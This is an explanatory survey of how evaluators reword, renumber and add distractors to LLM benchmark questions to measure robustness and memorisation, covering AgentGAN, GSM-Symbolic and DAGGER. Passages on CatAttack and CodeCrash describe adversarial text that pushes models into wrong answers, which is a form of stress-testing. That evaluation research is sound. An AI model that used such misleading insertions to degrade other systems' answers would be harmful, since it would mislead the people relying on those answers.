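One of the two problems is in the class P, which means that some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, with the number of steps growing no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The other is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one quickly, and a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

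In the seating problem in the first table, changing only the number of tables from two to three turns a problem in P into an NP-complete one. With two tables, seating one guest determines where all of that guest's enemies must sit, then where their enemies must sit, and so on. A program can follow these chains once and either finish or reach a contradiction. With three tables, each enemy still has a choice of two, and the choices multiply.

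Models solve these problems by writing a Python program, which has to pass every test case. The textbook name of a problem often gives away which algorithm to use, so the generator's job was to hide it. It had eleven strategies:

1. Take out textbook wording.
2. Move the same structure to another real-world setting.
3. Describe special structure by how it works and never by name.
4. Make a hard problem look as if it has an easy shortcut.
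5. Make an easy problem look as if it needs heavy machinery.
6. State limits indirectly, so that the reader has to work them out.
7. Set the task in a story where every detail matters.
8. Add true constraints that rule nothing out.
9. Present the task as one step in a larger workflow.
10. Give the constraints first and the objective afterwards.
11. Attack a particular shortcut that showed up in the solver panel's reasoning.

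The generator applied these rewordings at light, moderate or aggressive intensity, and sometimes combined two. Adding constraints that rule nothing out is similar to adding irrelevant information, which a later section covers.

The system that runs the process is called AgentGAN, after generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. No model learns anything in AgentGAN. The pressure comes from feedback between fixed models:

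1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the generator, receives the seed, its true class and the intended algorithm, and writes a new version.
2. A set of checks called the validity gate tests the draft. A program runs the trusted reference solution on the draft's worked examples, confirms that the limits and the input format are intact, and searches for forbidden names. A model outside the solver panel has to solve the draft. GPT-5.6 Luna then scores it out of 5 for clarity, completeness, faithfulness and naturalness, and only a 5 for faithfulness is good enough.
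3. If a draft fails, GPT-5.3-Codex criticises it and the generator revises it.
4. The four models of the solver panel attempt each accepted version. An analysis of their reasoning looks for a shortcut that all the successful models share, and for the phrase in the problem that makes it possible.
5. The generator removes that phrase with as small an edit as it can, and the new version goes back to the gate. The loop stops when every panel model has failed or after ten rounds.

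The researchers then tested twelve models outside the panel on the seed questions and the final versions. The results therefore exclude the panel's failures, which had guided the rewriting, although some of the twelve models are closely related to panel members.

| Class of problem | Accuracy on seeds | Accuracy on final rewrites | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 86.0% | 56.4% | 29.6 points |
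| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | 19.5 points |

Accuracy fell most on problems in P that models had solved almost perfectly under their textbook names. Accuracy on finding cliques and independent sets in interval graphs (groups of time slots that all overlap, or of which no two overlap) fell by 52.3 points from 99.0%. Sayeedi and colleagues take this as a sign that models had been recognising familiar phrasing. That is plausible, since the right algorithm for a problem in P is often a standard one that a model could recall from the problem's name.

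It is less clear whether disguise does more harm to problems in P. Models lost about a third of their correct answers in both classes, 34% in P and 32% among the NP-complete problems. On the logistic scale used in item response theory, the increase in difficulty is still about twice as large for P (1.56 against 0.79), but the problems in P also went through more rounds of rewriting, 6.6 on average compared with 5.0. The NP-complete figure is also odd, because the same twelve models averaged 41.9% on the final versions of those problems but 35.4% over all versions, including the earlier and supposedly easier ones. A difference in how the researchers weighted the versions might explain this.

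Some failures also had little to do with choosing an algorithm. Crashes caused 44.1% of the failed test cases on NP-complete problems, and nearly half of the crashes came from syntax or indentation errors, typically because the code was cut off or had prose mixed into it. Misreading the input format caused another 27.1%. The rewritten problems average 378 words, so their length may explain part of the drop. Slow programs were a smaller problem, since allowing ten times as long to run raised accuracy on NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%.

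Three students with programming contest experience compared 480 of the rewritten problems with their seeds. By majority vote, they judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful because the rewrite changed the task or introduced an error. Another 147 were faithful but stayed close to the original wording, and 313 were both faithful and well disguised. The researchers removed the 20, but if the rate is the same among the roughly 1,650 problems that nobody sampled, about 70 faulty ones remain. Faults at that rate could explain at most about 4 points of the drop. The true rate could be higher among the final versions, since a loop that rewards failure also rewards any broken problem that passes the gate.

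The averages also obscure how little the rewriting affected the strongest models on problems in P. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of all the rewritten versions, so rewriting can't have lowered its accuracy on them by more than 5.6 points on average. Gemini-3.8-Flash solved 90.5%, while Gemma-3-4B solved only 16.4%. Kimi K3, which was held out of the rewriting process, solved 87% of the rewritten problems in P and 37% of the NP-complete ones. This shows, as the researchers argue, that the gap between the classes carries over to new models. But without Kimi K3's scores on the seeds, it doesn't show that the rewriting made anything harder for that model, and 87% is about what the other twelve models averaged on the undisguised problems in P.

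### How consistent current frontier models are

The models in *The Wording Effect* are small and mostly old, so its results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, is a better guide. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the prompts within each family differ in wording, objects or layout. A change of objects or layout can change the answer, so the exam measures consistency under several kinds of slight change, not only rewording.

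Kelly and colleagues found that each of the top five models solved at least one prompt in every family. These models solved every prompt in 80.5% to 92.4% of families, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families with at least one prompt solved and the share with all prompts solved ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. More reasoning time helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

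These figures are close to what random errors would produce. If a model gets 96% of single prompts right and its errors are random, it would get all four prompts in a family right 85% of the time (0.96⁴). A model at 98% would do so 92% of the time. If the errors instead came from a few families that the model always got wrong, the strict score would be almost as high as the single-prompt score. So the leading models seem to make occasional mistakes on tasks they can do, and a slight change to a question gives them another chance to make one.

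The exam probably overstates how often this happens on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. That favours questions on which models are unreliable, though the filter is fairly loose. A question that each of the five models solved 95% of the time would still pass it 64% of the time. They filtered the seeds in May and June 2026, so the filter should affect newer models' scores less.

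### What rewording measures

Once a solver understands the new wording, the remaining work is the same as in the seed question. The pottery question takes slightly more reading than the chair question, but the solver still only has to multiply. Rewording can therefore make the text harder to understand and the method harder to recognise, but it adds little other difficulty. How much harder the question becomes depends on how much a model relied on familiar phrasing. Rewording added a lot of difficulty for many of the models that attempted P2NPCBench, but very little for GPT-5.6 Sol on problems in P. To challenge a frontier model, an evaluator will usually have to change the reasoning a question requires as well as its wording.

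A drop in accuracy after careful rewording is reasonable evidence that a model depended on the phrasing. It doesn't show whether the model had memorised that particular question or had only learned to associate certain words with a certain method. A steady score is harder to interpret, because a model may remember a question's answer without needing its exact text. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected mathematics problems that four small open models could complete word for word from part of the text. After GPT-4o-mini rephrased the problems, the same completion test flagged only 4% to 19% of them, although the models' training had not changed. The paper also cites an experiment in which training on paraphrased MMLU questions raised Llama 2's accuracy on the test from around 50% to nearly 89%. A model that has learned an answer in this way can keep answering correctly however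 the question is phrased, as long as the answer stays the same.

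## Changing the numbers

New numbers change the correct answer, so a model can no longer rely on a memorised one. If the workshop makes 137 chairs a day and sells them for $43 each, it makes 685 chairs a week and 2,055 in 3 weeks, which bring in $88,365 instead of the $7,200 a model may have memorised. The method for working out the answer is the same as before, but the multiplications are longer.

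### Writing a template

The usual tool is a template: the question with variables in place of its values, plus a program that computes the answer. For the chair question, the evaluator would:

1. Replace the values with variables. "A workshop makes *c* chairs a day, works *d* days a week and sells each chair for *p* dollars. How much money does it take in over *w* weeks?"
2. State the conditions. All four values must be positive, and *c*, *d* and *w* must be whole numbers. *d* can't exceed 7, and *p* should be a believable price for a chair.
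3. Write the solution as a formula, *c* × *d* × *w* × *p*, and check that the seed's values give the seed's answer (12 × 5 × 3 × 40 = 7,200).
4. Have a program sample values, discard any that break a condition, and put the rest into both the text and the formula.

The conditions are easy to get wrong. Suppose the seed were "A workshop makes 12 chairs a day, and each worker makes 4. How many workers are there?" Changing 12 to 14 gives three and a half workers. The template has to require the total to be a multiple of each worker's output, or sample the number of workers first and multiply to get the total. Intermediate results need conditions too. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, use a shopping problem in which a pack of sugar costs $1 less than a kilogram of apples. If the program sampled $3 for the apples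 and $5 for the difference, the sugar would have a negative price. They wrote their templates by hand, partly because some numbers can't vary.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used both automatic and human checks in *GSM-Symbolic*. A program confirmed that the seed's values met the conditions and reproduced its answer, and the researchers read ten random samples from each template. They also reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

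Even a published template can be faulty. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) includes the code for a problem that asks how likely two spinners are to give numbers with an even, two-digit product. The code can ask for products of up to ten digits. It can also add several numbers to the first spinner while the text still says it has four sections. GPT-4 solved the original but answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions. The researchers took this as a sign that its original answer was spurious, but the template's faults could explain the result just as well.

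A quicker method is to have a model alter the problem and solve its own version, but the answer key is then only as reliable as the model's solution. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to make training data. In one of its examples, fog crosses a 72-mile city at a speed that "decreases uniformly" to half its starting value. The model's answer of 384 minutes is correct if the speed falls steadily over time, but if it falls steadily over distance, the crossing takes about 399 minutes. A later section gives error rates for automatically produced keys.

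### Why scores fall when numbers change

A lower score on new numbers may mean that the model can no longer rely on a memorised answer, that longer numbers caused more arithmetic slips, or that the old method no longer works. For example, a solver can find the remainder when 7³ is divided by 5 by computing 343. If the exponent is changed to 2026, the solver needs an extra idea, which is that the remainders repeat every four powers.

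To test for memorisation, an evaluator should keep each new value about as long as the old one and work through a few samples to confirm that the same method still applies. Round numbers should also stay round, since 17 × 43 is harder than 12 × 40. To measure the effect of arithmetic, the evaluator can use longer numbers and test models with and without a calculator. If accuracy drops only without the calculator, arithmetic caused the drop.

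### GSM-Symbolic

In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published the best-known experiment with templates. They made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, with eight solved examples before every question. They also made sets in which they removed a clause from the questions, added one or two clauses, or added an irrelevant statement.

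| Model | Seeds | New values | One clause fewer | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 79.5% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 84.4% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 87.6% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
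| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 93.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

22 of the 25 models scored lower on the versions with new values than on the seeds, typically by 3 to 8 points. Changing only the names had little effect, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. The researchers suggested that some seeds had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

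Adding clauses had a much larger effect on the small models. In one seed question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The next version adds a rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, leaving $18. Sampling needs care here too, because a 20-minute call would never reach the third rate, so the added clause would not change the answer. Training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause slightly raised its score on the one-clause set but lowered its score on questions with two added clauses. o1-preview did about as well with two added clauses as with none.

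The irrelevant statements caused the largest drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant statement, generally didn't help.

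Apple never released this last set, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) built a similar one and reran the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable statements, and GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions. On the full set, scores fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the statements as truly irrelevant, and with those the drop was 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

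This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The filter may also have removed some fair distractors. For example, it rejected a statement that an item had been on sale for €12 "last month", which most readers would ignore when working out today's price. A second model, using the same categories, kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%.

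### How much of the numeric drop was real

The 5,000 new versions give a fairly precise estimate of accuracy, but the comparison also depends on 100 seeds that each model answered once. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the seeds right, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 93%. Its 82.1% accuracy on the new versions falls inside that interval.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) tested every model's drop in this way, using the published averages. The difference was not statistically significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. The researchers also compared seven unrelated models as a group and found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 with the largest model from each family, 0.078 with the smallest). They showed that chance predicts the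 greater spread in scores on harder sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated as a sign of pattern-matching. On 100 questions, a score near 50% varies by about 5 points from set to set, and a score near 95% by about 2.

Two of the four significant results, the base Gemma-7B's drop and the base Llama3-8B's improvement, may come from an error in the original table. The table lists the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, although they scored 50% and 33% on the seeds. It also lists 74.6% for both versions of Llama3-8B, which scored 61% and 74% on the seeds.

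Ivanova and colleagues had only averages, so they couldn't pair each seed with its own rewrites, and their test could easily miss a moderate drop. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Eight models' scores changed significantly, but the basic Gemma-7B's did not. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, so the effect was probably real for several of the eight. For the other 12, the experiment can't distinguish a small drop from none.

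In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question would answer every version of it correctly, so it is wrong to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. This argument is strongest for changes of name, because when the numbers change, even a solver who understands the question can make new arithmetic mistakes.

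Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range of the numbers, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new numbers clearly tended to be larger than the old ones. They measured a question's numerical load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, which roughly counts the digits the solver has to handle. The load of the chair question rises from 3.9 with its original numbers to 4.9 with 137 chairs at $43. When they controlled for this load, the effect of new values was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

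Arithmetic errors seem to explain only a small part of Gemma2-9B's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the calculations in its answers were correct on GSM8K, and 98.3% on the new versions. If each solution had four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, but it fell by 8. Długosz and colleagues likewise found no effect of number size that could explain the drop in this model or in Mathstral-7B, and they attribute both drops to patterns learned in training. Phi-2's drop, however, disappeared when the model wrote a Python function and a computer ran it, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem.

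### Larger numbers

Yang and colleagues varied the size of the numbers in 250 GSM8K questions. For each one, they generated 1,000 versions with values from 1 to 99 and another 1,000 with values from 1 to 9,999.

| Model | Seeds | Values 1–99 | Values 1–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 88.8% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 96.4% | 80.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8% | 73.6% | 34.5% |
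| Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 64.6% | 28.9% |
| WizardMath-7B | 86.8% | 62.9% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 37.3% | 19.4% |

The drop from the first column to the second probably overstates the effect of changing the numbers, because the original questions came from GSM8K's training questions. Developers are free to train on those, so the models may well have seen the answers. The drop from the second column to the third is better evidence of the effect of number size, since the questions in both columns use new values.

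To find out why answers were wrong, the researchers had another model replace the numbers in each solution with the template's variables. They counted a wrong answer as an arithmetic error if the resulting formula was correct, and as a reasoning error otherwise. Moving from two-digit to four-digit values raised arithmetic errors from an average of 17.9% of all answers to 44.8%, and reasoning errors from 14.1% to 19.2%. These shares are approximate because the conversion worked for only 90% of the solutions the researchers checked by hand.

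Some of the reasoning errors look like false difficulty. One template describes a laundromat where "it costs $50 for a washer", meaning one load of washing. In a version with larger numbers the washer costs $5,274, and Llama-3.1-70B treated this as the price of buying the machine. That amount is a more plausible price for a machine than for a wash, though Yang and colleagues suspect that longer numbers disturb the model's reasoning. The model solved 66.6% of this template's versions with small values and none with large ones. The researchers allowed unrealistic values because strict limits would have left too few versions of some questions, and they judged that such values rarely affected the reasoning.

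### Harder mathematics

Srivastava and colleagues applied the same idea to MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and called the result a functional benchmark. A program generates each problem's values, text and solution from a random seed, so an evaluator can produce a new test whenever needed. Writing the solutions as code also revealed some wrong answer keys in the original set.

In February 2024 they reported a "reasoning gap" of 58% to 80% across the models they tested. The gap is the percentage of its original score that a model loses when a problem counts only if the model solves the original and all three new versions. GPT-4's score fell from 26.0% to 10.8%, a drop of 15.2 percentage points, or 58% of its original score. The gap can't be negative, because a problem that a model fails in its original form doesn't count even if the model solves it with new values.

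GPT-4's starting score was low because the prompts were simple and didn't ask for step-by-step working, and the researchers expected better prompts to narrow the gap. They also warned that the program occasionally produced numbers of ten or more digits. On the other hand, 239 of the 541 problems that GPT-4 solved in every version had values that couldn't vary. Of the 1,060 problems with variable values that it had solved originally, it solved every version of only 302.

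Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, changed the numbers in problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem uses a grid with coordinates from 0 to 2011 and asks how many of its points cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. They changed 2011 to 4680, which changed the answer from 10,053 to 23,398. For a grid that runs to *N*, the answer is 5*N* − 2, so a model that has memorized the published solution can still substitute the new number.

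Almost all of the 19 models scored lower on the varied problems, but the results are little evidence about the effect of changing numbers, because only 37 of the 100 varied problems have new constants. The other 63 have new variable names and wording but the same answer. The size of the drop for o1-preview, the strongest model, is also unclear, because the paper's abstract reports a fall of 19.6 points, which it calls a 46.8% decrease, while the results section gives 17%. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) covers more of the competition, with four kinds of renaming and one deeper rewrite for each of 1,051 problems.

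*Putnam-AXIOM* also reports a more direct test of what such variations can detect, in which the researchers trained a model on test problems to imitate contamination. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the original problems and from 12% to 33% on the varied ones. The variations revealed most of the false improvement but not all of it, presumably in part because so many of them kept the original answers.

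### What new numbers do for current models

For school-level questions, new numbers of similar size add almost no difficulty for a frontier model. GPT-4o's score barely changed in 2024, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes the number-changed questions as saturated by 2026. An automated search covered in a later section also produced the rule that new values seldom make a question harder. Longer numbers can still cause errors when a model works without tools, but using code removes most of that difficulty. Długosz and colleagues found that number size had no significant effect even on eight small models when those models wrote programs.

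There is less evidence for harder mathematics and for other languages. The experiments on harder mathematics used models from 2023 to early 2025. MGSM-Pro, a multilingual version of GSM-Symbolic, gives each question five sets of values, according to Kosei Uemura's page at Mila, a Quebec AI institute. In many languages with little training data, models scored much lower when the digits changed.

New numbers are therefore most useful as a test for memorisation. The evaluator should keep the new values close in size to the seed's, run each seed several times as well as running its rewrites, and compare each rewrite with its own seed. A clear drop under those conditions suggests that the seed score was inflated. A steady score is weaker evidence that it was not, because a model may have trained on other versions of the same template. GSM-Symbolic's templates are public, and Röpke and colleagues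 built training data from all of them. Srivastava and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their programs secret and planning to release only three new sets of questions each quarter.

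## Adding irrelevant information and wrong options

Distractors, whether irrelevant facts or wrong options, leave the old answer key valid only if they really have no bearing on the answer.

### Four things to add

| Addition | Example for the chair question | Wrong answer it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless detail | "The workshop is in an old mill by the river." | None |
| Irrelevant number | "The wood for each chair costs $15." | $4,500, from subtracting the cost of the wood |
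| Misleading hint | "Hint: 3 weeks is 21 days, so start with 12 × 21." | $10,080, from counting days when the workshop is closed |
| Extra options | "$2,400" and "$1,440" in a multiple-choice version | $2,400, from stopping after one week, or $1,440, from forgetting the 5 days |

The correct answer is still $7,200 in all four cases, but a careless distractor can change it. If the generator adds "Two chairs a day are faulty," the workshop takes in $6,000 if it can't sell those chairs and $7,200 if it sells them at full price, and readers can't tell which is meant. "Two of each day's chairs are red" has the same form without the ambiguity. The cost of the wood is irrelevant only because the question is about how much the workshop *takes in*. If it were about how much the workshop *makes*, many readers would reasonably subtract the cost.

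Irrelevant numbers come in several forms. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *DAGGER*, use three, which for the chair question could be:

- a number about something else ("A workshop across the street makes 9 chairs a day");
- a property that doesn't matter ("Each chair weighs 6 kilograms");
- an event with no effect ("The owner thought about charging $45 but decided against it").

Their generator returned only the new sentence and the place to insert it, which kept it from altering the original text by accident.

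It also helps to write a neutral counterpart for each distractor. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three tempting clauses for each GSM-Symbolic template, and picked one that was plausible but had no effect on the answer. They then wrote a second clause of similar length that used the same number but didn't suggest a calculation. For example, the counterpart of "The wood for each chair costs $15" might be "The workshop is at 15 River Street." If a model fails only when the question includes the cost of the wood, the failure can't be due to the extra length or the extra number.

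### From reading tests to school mathematics

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a sentence to passages from SQuAD, a reading test. The sentence resembled the question but didn't answer it, and the reading systems of the time often took their answer from it anyway.

Freda Shi and colleagues applied the idea to GSM8K in 2023 with GSM-IC, which adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), accuracy fell sharply even on problems the models had solved in their original form. Showing the models worked examples that contained irrelevant sentences made them more robust.

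The distractors in GSM-IC are now easy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used the hardest ones, which match the problem's topic, mention people in overlapping roles and contain numbers close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 did not get worse on these problems when they reasoned for longer, although longer reasoning hurt models on some other tasks with distractors.

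### How much irrelevant numbers hurt

Scores dropped sharply when GSM-Symbolic added irrelevant statements to problems, but much of that drop probably came from statements that weren't clearly irrelevant. The same may be true of some later experiments. Al Nazi and colleagues added an average of 2.7 distractors to school problems in Bangla and tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. On the larger of their two problem sets, Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% and Gemma 3 12B from 72.3% to 48.7%. Qwen 3 8B, a reasoning model, fell from 81.1% to 66.9%, while its average response grew from 1,802 to 3,534 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Distractors that gave numbers about a related person or thing lowered scores the most.

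GPT-4.1 and one native speaker checked these problems, and about 98% of the planned 3,750 passed. By contrast, the model judges in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* rejected most statements. The statements in the two studies differ, but a 98% pass rate suggests the check was lenient, so false difficulty may explain part of the drop.

To help models handle distractors, DAGGER trains them to write each problem as a graph of calculations, with every quantity labeled relevant or irrelevant. A program then computes the answer from the relevant quantities. A Gemma 3 12B model trained this way scored 66.8% on the problems with distractors, almost the same as Qwen 3 8B, while using about a tenth as many tokens. It still scored 12 points lower than it did without distractors.

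Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided the validity problem by having a program write the questions. The program builds a network of quantities, marks the ones needed for the answer, and turns others into distractors. On five-step problems, raising the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%.

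These scores are much stricter than ordinary accuracy because one wrong equation or undefined quantity fails the whole solution. Final answers held up better, but a blind guess is right about one time in five because the problems use arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5. The researchers conclude that distractors do more damage in longer problems, and they fit a formula in which errors grow as a power of the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems, their exponent of 0.49 means errors should nearly quadruple between 1 and 15 distractors. Its failures on the strict score rose only from 57% to 81%, so the formula doesn't fit that score.

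The best evidence on stronger models comes from logic puzzles. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of rules and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. A program made distractors by copying a real rule and replacing one of its conditions, or by linking an existing property to new ones. For example, if a real rule lets students graduate once they have passed an exam and taken a course, a distractor might concern students who have passed the exam and own a bicycle. A language model translated the rules into English and back into logic, and an automated theorem prover checked that the answer hadn't changed. Each column below covers 576 puzzles.

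| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 2 puzzles without distractors and 7 with twenty distractors, while GPT-5.4 missed 11 and 21. These differences are small enough to be chance. Reasoning seems to provide most of the protection against distractors, as DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.5 points with reasoning off and 2.6 with it on. Strong models still differ in robustness. An automated search, described in a later section, found distractors that hurt GPT-5's performance but not that of some rival models.

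Qu and Gomes investigated where in Llama-3.3-70B's processing distractors cause errors. They took questions that the model solved with a neutral clause but failed with a tempting one, and copied its internal representation of the neutral version into its processing of the tempting version. Copying at layers up to about 22 of 80 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Their other experiments suggest that the model selects which calculations to perform between these layers. It therefore seems to interpret the story and do the arithmetic correctly, but choose the wrong calculations.

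They also doubled the output of 134 attention heads (components that carry information between words) that tended to steer the model away from the distractor. This corrected 51% of its wrong answers. Doubling a similar number of heads picked at random from other layers corrected 19%, which suggests that the model had been close to the right answer on some of the questions it failed.

### Irrelevant sentences and documents

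Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would mislead a model on any problem. In CatAttack, their system, GPT-4o added text to a problem and revised it up to 20 times, until DeepSeek V3 failed. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems, and DeepSeek R1 also failed 114 of those. When the researchers checked these failures by hand, only 60% of the problems still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent successes were real.

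They then added three reusable sentences to 225 other problems: advice to save 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong answer ("Could the answer possibly be around 175?"). R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts with no added sentence would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time.

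The results for each sentence on its own give a fairer comparison. Adding the suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, and adding the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The cat fact apparently left R1's error rate unchanged, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles errors. R1's starting error rate was 1.5%, so doubling it adds only three or four failures in 225 problems.

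With an added sentence, 28% of R1's responses and 26% of o1's were also more than 1.5 times as long as the response to the original problem. Some of the increase is probably chance, since response length varies between attempts at the same question.

Longer distractions can lower scores more. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave models a random document, an unrelated chat, or a misleading text written for the question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.4% with no distractor, 72.0% with either the random document or the unrelated chat, and 69.8% with the misleading text. For gpt-oss-120b, the unrelated chat did more harm than the misleading text, lowering its GPQA score from 78.2% to 65.9% rather than 73.2%.

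Lee and colleagues' headline result, a drop of "up to 80%", is for an 8-billion-parameter model and depends on the type of average. They used the harmonic mean of eleven scores, which a single score near zero pulls down sharply, and this model scored 0.8% on one test. The ordinary average of the same scores falls by 45%.

### Misleading comments and hints

Programs are useful for testing misleading text because comments don't change what a program does, and anyone can run it to confirm the answer. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of short Python programs with comments that contradicted the code. GPT-4o wrote the comments, and the researchers removed any that weren't clearly wrong. They also tested plausible but false hints about the output.

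When 17 models answered without working through the code, misleading comments lowered their accuracy by an average of 13.5 points and false hints by 11.1. Step-by-step reasoning helped, especially with hints, which then cost models about 6% of their original accuracy instead of 20%. Lam and colleagues also tested dedicated reasoning models. On 479 questions from LiveCodeBench, false hints had these effects:

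| Model | No hint | False hint | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 → 3,713 |

o3-mini lost more accuracy at high reasoning effort than at low. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B barely lost any accuracy but needed more than twice as many tokens, an increase that an evaluator who records only accuracy would miss. On four questions, QwQ-32B worked out the correct output but, because of the hint, kept rechecking it for more than 32,000 tokens.

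A misleading comment can also make a question easier. When the models had to find an input that would produce a given output, misleading comments slightly raised their average accuracy. Several inputs could be correct, and the comments happened to suggest shortcuts that worked. Evaluators should therefore check whether a distractor helps models find a correct answer, as well as whether it changes the answer.

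### More options

Extra options lower the score a model can get by guessing. If a model can correctly answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

| Answers known | Four options | Ten options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| 95% | 96.25% | 95.5% | 0.75 points |

When a model already answers nearly every question correctly, extra options make little difference unless the model picks one of them over the answer it would otherwise have chosen. The best wrong options are answers that a likely mistake would produce, such as $2,400 or $10,080 for the chair question, rather than implausible ones such as $3. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, increased the number of options from four to ten, but it also added questions that need more reasoning, so we can't tell how much the extra options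 lowered its scores.

### Answer pooling

Multiple choice also lets a model reach an answer by ruling out the other options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reduces this advantage without writing new options. It combines the options from several questions about the same passage or topic into one list and asks the model to match each question to an answer, using each option at most once. If the chair question shares a list with "How much does the workshop take in each week?", the correct answer to that question, $2,400, becomes a tempting wrong answer to the chair question.

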